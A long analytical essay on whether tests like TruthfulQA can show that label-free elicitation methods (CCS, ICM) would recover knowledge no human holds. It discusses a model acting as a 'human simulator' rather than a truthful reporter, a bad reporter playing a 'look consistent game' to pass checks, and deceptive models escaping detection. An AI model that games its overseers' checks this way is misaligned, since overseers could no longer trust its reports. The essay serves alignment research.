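# Whether tests on popular misconceptions can stand in for knowledge no human holds

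## What misconception tests measure and what they are meant to stand in for

Label-free elicitation is a family of methods for getting a language model's answers to true/false questions without learning from any human-supplied answers. Developers normally have people write sample answers or rate the model's own, then train the model towards what those people wrote or preferred. A label-free method starts with only the questions and uses general properties of truth, such as the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It searches for answers with those properties in the model's predictions or in its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output).

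People want such methods because humans can't always tell whether a model's answer is correct. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and that a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. Neither problem is serious while somebody can check the answer. But suppose a model has inferred, from scattered results in thousands of papers, that a standard medical treatment does nothing, while every guideline recommends it. Nobody would label that question correctly, because the labellers would consult the guidelines. A method that doesn't rely on human labels has at least a chance of finding the right answer.

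Somebody has to know the answers before anyone can score the method, so it can't be tested on the questions it is meant for, which no human can answer. Whether a test result carries over to those questions is a matter of external validity, the extent to which a finding from a test setting holds in the setting the test represents. The usual compromise is a misconception testbed, a set of questions on which a popular belief is false and reference works give the correct answer. Much of the model's training text contains the popular falsehood, so a model that merely repeats what people commonly write will get the questions wrong, and a method that gets them right must be doing something else.

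### TruthfulQA

The standard test is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), a set of 817 questions, most of them one sentence long, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. Examples include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (nothing in particular, though many people expect arthritis) and whether coughing can stop a heart attack (it can't). The questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because they are likely in its training text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they aimed the test at, also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but that mistake came from failing to learn multiplication, whereas a model gives the arthritis answer because it has learned its training text well.

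Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in two rounds. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and removed those the model consistently answered correctly over repeated samples, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model first.

*TruthfulQA* counts an answer as true only if it is literally true of the real world, roughly by the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia, so a claim that holds only within astrology or folklore counts as false. According to its appendix, the true answers came directly from Wikipedia or another listed source, with common variants added. The false answers also drew on web searches for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories on the topic. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include cremation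 and a cemetery in Glendale, and the false answers include suspended animation and a grave beneath a Pirates of the Caribbean ride. Every question comes with a source that supports its true answers. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a question could be included only if somebody had already published the correct answer.

Two outside researchers checked the answer key. One chose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the authors on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. The authors attributed some of the disagreement to haste, reworded 43 questions, and estimated that readers would still dispute between 2% and 6% of their evaluations. The often-quoted human score of 94% therefore comes from one person who could look things up online. It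 is a weak baseline for human ability in general, but it does show that an informed person who looks things up will agree with the key on nearly every question.

The best model of 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that warned against common myths, was truthful on 58% of questions. This figure overstates how well it did, because the scoring counted "I have no comment" as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, against 87% for the human participant. The warning raised the truthful share from about 20% to 58% but the true and informative share only from 18% to 21%, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to remove the misconception, for instance by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies, the larger models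 did better. This is good evidence that the popular beliefs, rather than the phrasing of the questions, caused most of the errors.

These scores are now out of date. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) introduced a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Lin, Chua and Evans judged that the strongest model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although nobody had measured people on that version. Larger models no longer did worse, even among base models, which have only been pretrained on text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. The top score on LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* is only 77.5%, but the leaderboard covers just 17 models, and the leading ones are small and openly available, so it doesn't show how well frontier models do. The benchmark is still useful for label-free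 elicitation because experiments there usually start from a base model, and Lin, Chua and Evans found that base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which leaves a gap for an elicitation method to close.

Part of that gap has nothing to do with truth. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The two-answer version reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that never sees the question, only six features of an answer's style, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. It sorts true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false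 ones, as one would expect when the true answer is so often a debunking. Removing the worst-affected pairs leaves 476 of 790 and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The classifier learned from correct labels, so its success does not prove that any label-free method relies on style. Still, a method that looks for any regular difference between answers might find this one, so a label-free score between 60% and 70% on the unfiltered set is weak evidence that the method has found anything deeper than style.

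Lin and colleagues wrote in *TruthfulQA* that a strong score does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain. Using the benchmark as a proxy for questions beyond human knowledge requires its results to generalise much further.

### Two methods that use no labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads answers from a model's activations instead of its output. The researcher turns each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's hidden state for each, typically the activations at the last token in the final layer.

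The two hidden states differ because one statement is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes the difference in wording by normalisation. It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, then does the same for the "No" statements. The two groups no longer form separate clusters, and the hope is that the remaining difference within each pair has to do with truth.

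A probe, here a simple linear formula with adjustable weights, then turns each normalised hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true. Call the two numbers for a question p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term, the confidence term, prevents this by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair at 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05. The confidence term is not enough by itself, since a probe could make it zero by assigning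 0 to both statements. To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) with 1 − p(no) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

The loss does not depend on which statements are true, so a perfectly consistent probe that swaps true and false has exactly the same loss as one that gets them right. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires a little information from the answer key. They also sketched a way to choose between the readings without labels, using conjunctions of statements. For questions that nobody can answer, researchers would have to use a method like that, or choose the reading on easy questions and assume that it still holds on hard ones.

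The original tests of CCS used ten ordinary datasets, including film reviews and news topics. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. None of the tests required knowledge that the people who made the datasets lacked.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses the model's predictions in place of its activations. It begins with a collection of claims and looks for a way of marking each one True or False that scores well on this measure:

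score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

ICM computes mutual predictability by taking one claim at a time, showing the model the other claims with their labels, and recording the log probability that the model gives to the claim's own label. The sum over all claims is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can detect. Labelling every claim True would also be highly predictable, so ICM counts contradictions to exclude such trivial solutions. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the count of contradictions.

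TruthfulQA supplied 2,560 training claims, which allow 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, too many to search exhaustively. ICM instead builds up its labels step by step. It first labels a few claims at random (eight usually works well). It then repeatedly picks another claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, fixes any contradictions, and recomputes the score. ICM keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep the label if the score falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search proceeds and as the drop in score grows, which helps the search escape a poor start. Earlier labels can be revised throughout. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels, which on TruthfulQA worked about as well as fine-tuning on the correct ones.

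The contradiction rule contributes rather little to that success. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the TruthfulQA results became only moderately worse, and they attribute most of the success to mutual predictability. ICM therefore mainly finds a labelling that reflects one coherent concept for the model. Only the wording of each item indicates which concept that is. Each item gives a question and a claim and ends "I think this Claim is", followed by True or False. That wording fits a report of the facts and a report of somebody's opinion equally well.

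### Whose answers come out

Both methods are meant to extract latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds and can use but does not reliably state. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS requires a model that can evaluate whether an input is true and actually does so while processing it, and they say it is unclear when this happens. If a model has never connected the relevant facts, neither method has anything to extract.

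Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center popularised the general problem as "eliciting latent knowledge". In their running example, a camera watches a diamond in a room, and an AI system predicts what the camera will show. The diamond is safe in one scenario, but in another a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera to show the same picture. A second component is then trained to answer questions about the room. *ELK prize results* explains that this component might be a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the screen would and says the diamond is safe in both scenarios. Or it might be a direct reporter, which the Center calls a "direct translator". This answers from the AI system's latent knowledge and says in the second scenario that the diamond is gone. The two give identical answers whenever the picture can be trusted.

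The simulated human may have very good judgment, since the Alignment Research Center has in mind the limit of a process in which AI helps people train further AI, which in turn helps people. How well a simulating method does on TruthfulQA depends on whom it simulates. A method that simulates the average contributor to an internet forum will fail the test. One that simulates a careful reader of Wikipedia will pass it, and so will a direct reporter, provided the model has absorbed the corrections.

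The same ambiguity arises inside the model. A truth feature is whatever in the model tracks whether a statement is actually true, so far as the model can tell. An expert-judgment feature is whatever tracks what well-informed people would say about it. Experts rarely assert a statement together with its negation, and their opinions on one topic help to predict their opinions on another, so a labelling that follows expert judgment can do well on the CCS loss and on the ICM score alike. (For CCS, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that features other than truth can satisfy the loss.)

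Which feature a method finds then depends largely on salience, meaning how prominently the model represents a feature and so how easily a search without labels will find it. Burns and colleagues were encouraged that truth seemed to be salient. When they replaced the CCS loss with a standard procedure that picks out the direction in which the normalised pairs vary most, average accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 70.1%. But a salient feature need not track truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages during normalisation removes the most salient difference, the wording, but the next most salient one need not be knowledge. Wen and colleagues showed that a method can also fail when the feature it is meant to find isn't salient. They used a deliberately arbitrary task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned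 the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since the model had no reason to associate the sun with quality.

On a question about a popular misconception, a feature that tracks truth and a feature that tracks expert judgment give the same answer, so the score cannot show which one the method found. The two features give different answers only where informed people are wrong or have no view.

| | Popular misconception | Knowledge no human holds |
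|---|---|---|
| The falsehood | In the training text, often many times | In the training text if people believe it; otherwise nobody has written it |
| The truth | In the training text, as a published correction | In no text |
| Informed human opinion | Right | Wrong or silent |
| Simulator of an informed human | Gives the true answer | Gives a false answer or none |
| Direct reporter | Gives the true answer, if the model has absorbed the correction | Gives the true answer, if the model has worked it out |

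## The case that success on misconceptions carries over

In 2022 Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, published an essay arguing that label-free methods that work on questions people can grade might also work on questions beyond human knowledge. Burns imagined a future language model that predicts news articles from their dates well enough to predict articles from future dates. Such a model would, in an important sense, know more about the world than any person. Researchers in 2022 could only experiment on much weaker models, so they needed a reason to expect their results to hold for the stronger one.

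Training on human ratings works only while the raters can judge the answers, so its success on misconceptions gives no reason to expect success on questions beyond human knowledge. CCS doesn't depend on raters. It takes paired hidden states, with no indication of whether anybody knows the answers, and runs the same calculation on a question about cats as on an unsolved problem in biology. If it works on the first and fails on the second, the model's activations must differ in some way between the two. Burns concluded that success on human-level examples "may provide meaningful evidence" about superhuman ones.

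This reasoning seems to apply well to popular misconceptions, because many human labellers would get questions about them wrong. A label-free method that answers those questions correctly has done better than those people's labels would have allowed.

The argument works only if a model's activations on questions nobody can answer resemble its activations on ordinary questions in the relevant way. Burns defended this assumption with several hypotheses about how models represent truth.

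### Why a model would keep track of truth

Language models learn features that help them predict text. For example, a model that detects that a film review is hostile can better predict the next sentence. Burns suggested that truth is useful in the same way. If a passage has been accurate so far, its next statement is probably accurate too, so a model that tracks accuracy can predict that statement better.

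Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how large the advantage could be. They built an artificial language in which each training example contains two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct. Otherwise random answers replace both of them. A model that notices whether the first fact is correct can predict the second one better, and when there are very many possible answers its average saving on that prediction, in bits, is

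H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit if half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on this language. The models first memorised the facts, and later developed an internal separation between true and false examples, which they used to adjust their confidence.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had certainly happened or certainly not happened. Two events from the same article were both marked "not happened" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs, against 0.044%). This is only indirect evidence that falsehoods cluster, because an article can mention an event that didn't happen without saying anything false, as when it correctly reports that a merger fell through.

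The definition of truth in the experiment is a bigger problem for Burns's argument. In the artificial language, the correct answer is the one that most often follows a given subject in the training data. The experiment therefore explains why a model would represent agreement with most of its training text, which differs from truth on questions where informed people are wrong.

Burns had a separate argument about questions that no human can answer. Suppose a prompt listed such questions, each followed by its correct answer, and the model knew those answers. A good enough predictor should notice the pattern and answer the next question correctly too. To do this, it would need to represent whether a statement is true, not just whether people would believe it. This seems plausible, but nobody can write such a prompt, and hardly any training text was written by someone who knew such answers, so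 a model may get little practice. Burns thought that careful prompting or a change to the training could make up for this. Paul Christiano, in reply, was less sure that the model would represent such truths in a simple form.

### Why truth might be easy to pick out

A method without labels also needs some way to tell truth from the thousands of other things a model represents. Burns's answer was that truth obeys logical constraints and most other features don't. For example, the feature "this statement mentions an animal" has the same value for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so a probe that tracks it must give both statements the same number. That probe's CCS loss can't fall below 0.2, whereas the loss of a probe that tracks truth can get close to zero.

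Burns acknowledged that human opinion satisfies the same constraints. The essay predicts that a very capable model will represent "what a human would say" alongside what the model itself believes, and perhaps also "what a misaligned AI system would say". But Burns expected few such truth-like features. On a random question, it may help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so. It rarely helps to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, and a model probably won't do so unless the prompt mentions Gates.

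If the features are few, researchers could list them by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no new probe reaches a low loss. One of these probes should be the truth feature. Choosing among N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, and Burns guessed that one to three bits would be enough, which means two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would be very little compared with the labels that ordinary training requires. Burns also hoped to obtain these bits without human labels, for instance by checking which candidate stays confident on questions where people have no opinion.

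A reader of the essay objected that the list could be astronomically long. A model might store each of d unrelated facts in its own dimension, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A probe could treat either sign as "true" in each dimension, and every combination of choices would give a perfectly consistent set of answers. That makes 2ᵈ consistent probes, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred facts. The reader thought this arrangement unlikely, but suggested that real models might store facts in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts and the other rejects. These groups, the reader argued, could combine in the same way.

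In the imagined model, choosing the right probe takes d bits, or one label for every fact, so the method would save no labeling. Consistency alone therefore can't guarantee a short list. Burns's hypothesis has to rest on the claim that models compute only a few truth-like features because only a few are useful for prediction. This could well be right, but someone has to check it in trained networks, and getting a good score on a misconception testbed doesn't do that.

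### When prompts mislead the output

In the CCS paper's experiment closest to the intended use, a model's output gets worse but its activations do not. Burns and colleagues placed a series of questions with absurd answers before each test question, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give wrong answers even if it has the information to give right ones.

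For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the prefix reduced the accuracy of calibrated prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was 82.1% accurate without the prefix and 83.8% with it.

The prefix did separate what UnifiedQA output from what a probe could recover from it, but it had little effect on most of the other models. Averaged over five models, it lowered prompting accuracy by only 1.8 points and did not lower CCS accuracy. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the false content did. They did see some signs of imitation. After the prefix, which includes several numerical answers, UnifiedQA gave high probability to numbers when asked whether a film review was positive.

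The result also depends on which part of the model CCS is applied to. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The figures above come from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the decoder, the prefix reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output. One would expect this difference between encoder and decoder if the model computes the answer early and loses it on the way to the output.

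Two other results suggest that CCS does more than copy the model's output. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. In a set-up designed to make the output of a model called DeBERTa nearly useless, CCS classified reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the output.

This evidence doesn't distinguish a truth feature from an expert-judgment feature. No informed person thinks the Olympics took place on the moon, so a probe that tracked informed opinion would have stayed just as accurate despite the misleading prefix.

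Burns was open about this. The essay includes a list of things that the CCS paper does not show:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans don't know the answer;
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- that researchers will be able to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say;
- that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge;
- that CCS can detect lying by a model that is actively deceptive;
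- that CCS is a finished method, ready for use.

The point about human opinion is the most damaging to the case for carry-over. Elsewhere in the essay, Burns suspects that the language models of the time had truth-like features corresponding very roughly to what a human would say is true, "and that's it", and that a separate feature for the model's own view would appear only in superhuman models. If so, CCS succeeded in 2022 by finding a human-opinion feature, because the models had no other kind of truth-like feature. Its success would then show that a label-free search can find a truth-like feature when a model has only one kind, but not which kind it would find in a model with both.

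### Matching correct labels

CCS also reached only 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues tested it, even though they chose the best layer and the better of the two readings. Their own method, ICM, did far better there. The table shows how accurate a Llama 3.1 base model was on TruthfulQA and three other tasks after learning from ICM's labels, and after learning from labels supplied by people or the datasets.

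| Task | With ICM labels | With supplied labels | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | Published reference answers |
| GSM8K, judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | The benchmark's worked solutions |
| Alpaca, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) | Majority vote of four people |
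| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | The writers' own reports |

Wen and colleagues write that they found these results "too good to be true" and looked for mistakes. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with different code on another model. To test whether any labels of roughly the right accuracy would do, they also flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. The model learned substantially less from these labels than from ICM's. So ICM's mistakes are less harmful than random ones, perhaps because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

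The correct answer on Alpaca is whichever one most of four human raters preferred. ICM beat labels from single raters, which shows that it is good at predicting a panel's opinion, the skill of a human simulator. The same procedure found published truth on TruthfulQA and human preference on Alpaca, and only the wording of the task indicated which one to look for.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give further reasons for caution in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. The data that ICM uses include identifiers showing which combinations of labels are possible. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the identifiers for TruthfulQA force two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when the answer key gives them the same one. If a question comes with four false answers and the model is sure that one of them is false, the other three must be labelled false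 too. This leaks information from the answer key, but it can't explain the whole result, since ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the consistency rule.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Much simpler methods nearly matched the published results. One such method asked the model for labels, showed it those labels as examples, and asked again. In a way this helps Burns's case, because label-free success doesn't depend on one delicate algorithm, but it also means that these benchmarks are easy. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training on more than ten times as many correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly failed to improve with more questions. Shrivastava and colleagues saw "no strong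 reason" to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge. In a follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for the factual accuracy of political statements. Nearly every method they tried tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than accuracy.

ICM also fits Burns's original argument less well than CCS does. The 2022 essay distinguishes a weak sense of "unsupervised", which covers any use of a pretrained model's predictions, from the stronger sense that Burns cared about. ICM relies on those predictions, which CCS avoids because they are essentially predictions of what humans would write.

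A theory of why ICM works makes the difficulty clearer. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the model:

coherence = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + log P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

ICM maximises a closely related quantity, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of methods, preferring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available because it has learned from so much text or, in their words, because "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior".

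Burns was right that a label-free search has no information about which questions people can answer. But the model it searches has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The theory gives a reason to expect success where that writing is a good guide to the correct answers, but not where informed writers agree on something false, since the most coherent answers there may be the false ones they agree on.

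### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues used the author-gender task to try to test ICM where models are far better than people. They gave the model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and it had to say which one the man wrote. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, tried the same task. They scored 60% on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on 48 training pairs, where guessing gives 50%. With only 100 test pairs, the human score could easily be off by five points or more, but chance is very unlikely to explain the model's 20-point lead.

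This is better evidence for carry-over than TruthfulQA. A method that imitated the annotators would have scored about 60%, while ICM scored about 80% without any correct labels. This result shows that label-free elicitation can work where the available human graders are nearly useless.

The task covers a case in which human graders fail, but it does not show that the method can work where the truth is written nowhere. The bloggers reported their own gender, which is how Wen and colleagues could score the task. Ordinary text also contains a vast number of passages whose writers reveal their gender, through a name at the top or a mention of "my husband". A model can learn from these correctly labeled examples how men and women tend to write. The annotators had read far less text and had presumably never studied it for this purpose.

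People rarely publish their guesses about who wrote an anonymous blog post, so a model also has little reason to form a detailed picture of expert judgment that it could report instead of the truth. In the medical example, by contrast, every guideline recommends a useless treatment, so the model would have read the experts' answer thousands of times.

ICM also has less to elicit here than the published figures suggest. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy from simply asking the base model. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75%, perhaps because they worded the prompt differently, and only about 78% when they gave the model correctly labelled examples. When they ran ICM on the task, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. On their figures, the base model already does much better than the annotators when simply asked, so most of the superhuman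 performance needs no special method.

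## The case that it does not carry over

Sceptics can accept all the published scores. They argue that expert opinion matches the truth on popular misconceptions, so a method that reports expert opinion would score as well as one that reports the truth. Such a method would be useless on questions whose answers no human knows, which is where people hoped to use it.

### Two methods with the same score

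Suppose a test has 200 misconception items and experts are right about 190 of them. A method that reports simulated expert opinion would score 95%, and so would a method that tracks the truth with a 5% error rate. Suppose both methods then answer 200 frontier questions, which are at the edge of what anyone knows, and experts would be wrong about 60 of these. Nobody can mark the answers today, but suppose somebody later can.

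| Method | 200 misconception items | 200 frontier questions | The 60 that experts get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports expert opinion | 190 right (95%) | 140 right (70%) | 0 right |
| Tracks truth, with 5% error throughout | 190 right (95%) | 190 right (95%) | 57 right |
| Tracks truth, with 30% error on frontier questions | 190 right (95%) | 140 right (70%) | 42 right |

The bottom row shows a model that knows less about harder questions. Its total on the frontier questions is no better than the expert simulator's, but it is far more useful, because the expert simulator gives only answers the experts could have given themselves.

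A longer misconception test doesn't help. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score if the method tracks truth) / P(score if it reports expert opinion)

where the odds are those of truth-tracking against expert opinion. If a score near 95% is equally likely either way, the fraction is one and the odds stay where they were. Someone who thought expert opinion three times as likely before the test should still think so afterwards, whether the test had 200 items or 20,000.

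The individual mistakes are more informative than the total score. The expert simulator misses exactly the ten items that experts get wrong, while the truth-tracking method probably gets nine or ten of those right. But a researcher can see this difference only if the answer key is right where the experts are wrong, and TruthfulQA takes its key from Wikipedia and other published sources. If those sources share the experts' ten mistakes, the simulator matches the key on every item and scores 100%. The truth-tracking method scores lower, at about 90.5%, because it matches the key on only about 181 items, nearly all of them among the 190 that the key has right.

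### A simulator that fits all the checkable data

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the underlying worry a year before CCS appeared. It considered the obvious way to train the component that answers questions about the diamond, where people label scenes they fully understand and hope the component stays honest on harder ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the AI system and the human as each having a network of linked variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. A direct reporter translates the AI system's variables into the human's, while a human simulator answers as a person would who had only the planned actions and the video. The training data come from scenes on which the two agree, so they give no reason to prefer the direct reporter. If people mislabel some scenes, training favours the simulator, because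 it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues then tried to rule out the simulator with harder data. One person secretly operates the vault and supplies the labels, while another only watches. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A watcher who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a component that simulates this watcher gives the wrong answer. But a component that simulates a more thorough watcher, who checks all 100, gives the right one. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about labels from people whose AI assistants do science for them. Each improvement in the data only means that a simulator has to imitate a more capable human.

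The same thing would happen with a harder misconception test. If researchers replaced the question about cracking knuckles with one that only a rheumatologist would get right, a model simulating a rheumatologist would pass.

Checking answers against each other looks more promising, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. A human simulator might report tampering in a scene where the thief leaves a visible trace and deny it in a nearly identical scene without one, and a person comparing the two answers might notice. They reply that a bad reporter could play the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers would survive the checks. If cheating were impossible, consistency alone would settle what is true, whereas people usually need something else, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. Cheating might also take little computation, since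 the amount depends mostly on how humans reason and need not grow with the AI system's picture of the world. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might favour honest answers.

The consistency check in CCS covers only negation. A reader of Burns's essay suggested a much stronger check that also covers implication, so that a feature that marks both P and "if P then Q" as true should mark Q as true. Doctors might accept the result of each trial and still endorse a guideline that the results together contradict. A faithful simulation of those doctors would repeat the contradiction, while a feature that tracks truth would not. Label-free methods could use this difference to tell the two apart, although they would miss a simulation of doctors who had noticed the contradiction and explained it away. A misconception test is a poor place to try the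 idea, because expert opinion on those questions is mostly correct and so contains few contradictions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. In one example, an AI system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of recognising correct code. The two methods give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

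The theorem concerns training that rewards a system for answers its evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided that it doesn't favor any one system over others that perform equally well on the training questions. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, every optimal system will simulate the evaluator.

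Friedl and colleagues' reasoning also applies to how researchers choose a method, even when the method, like CCS, reads activations and uses no labels or feedback. Researchers usually try several methods and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark. They are then choosing by answers alone, and on a misconception testbed the answer key agrees with expert opinion nearly everywhere.

The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Something other than the score could favour the truth, most plausibly that a model represents the truth more simply than the alternatives. Christiano, replying to Burns's essay, gave better than even odds that honest answering is simpler for a model than cheating, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave a 75–80% probability to the related hypothesis that a very capable model will represent truths beyond human knowledge in an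 accessible way, perhaps after some change to its prompt or training. These informed guesses don't make a misconception score more informative, but they show that someone can take the possibility of a simulator seriously without thinking it the more likely outcome.

### How many knowers a model simulates

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* rejects Burns's hope that a model would have only a few truth-like features. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and people with various superstitions helps a model predict internet text. These beliefs already have the consistency that a label-free method looks for, so even with further consistency requirements, the method could still find somebody else's beliefs.

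In an online post about the work, Farquhar and co-authors extended the argument to simulated knowers that aren't human. For instance, a superintelligent system with bad goals would probably have a very good model of one with good goals. A system considering whether some claim is true might also imagine a version of itself that is wrong about that claim and right about everything else. Imagining what would follow if one were wrong is an ordinary way to reason. Since the two differ only on that claim, no test on other questions could distinguish the imagined version's beliefs from the system's own.

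Farquhar and four co-authors also published their credences. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with putting alignment strategies into practice, and 70% confident that the same is true of label-free consistency methods in general. Carry-over is a question about the whole family of methods, so the 70% figure is more relevant here, and it leaves a substantial chance that the conclusion is wrong for the family.

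They also reported a failed experiment. They had written statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, expecting CCS to pick up the beliefs of people with that stance, but it mostly produced inconsistent and inaccurate classifiers. They still thought their hypothesis that CCS can find the beliefs of other entities was probably right, though they were less confident than before. Most of them put the probability at around 90–95%, and one put it at 75%.

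The weak point in their argument is the step from what a model *can* represent to what it *does* represent on a given question. A model that could work out a flat-earther's view of a chemistry problem is unlikely to do so unless the text mentions one. Burns's hypothesis was about features that a model represents consistently, and there could be far fewer of these than people it can imitate. Farquhar and co-authors suggest that some features may appear only under a particular prompt. There would then be fewer features to consider for any one prompt, but the model's own belief might not be among them.

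Misconception tests help shorten such a list. Suppose a model has 64 truth-like features, so that choosing one takes six bits. If 60 of them track groups who share popular misconceptions, a misconception test eliminates those 60 and supplies four of the six bits. The four remaining features might be the model's own belief, expert opinion, and the opinions of two well-informed simulated characters. More misconception items cannot supply the last two bits, because all four features give the right answers. The dispute over numbers therefore matters less than it seems, since a single rival feature that also gives the right answers is enough to leave the test undecided.

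### Whether a pretrained model contains only simulated people

One participant in the discussion of that post took the stronger view that a base model has no secret knowledge of its own for a direct reporter to report, because it has learned only to predict text that people produced, so everything in it simulates people. The nearest thing would be a kind of average human opinion on each question, which the model then adjusts to suit whoever is supposed to be speaking. The participant guessed that researchers might find this average about halfway through the model's layers.

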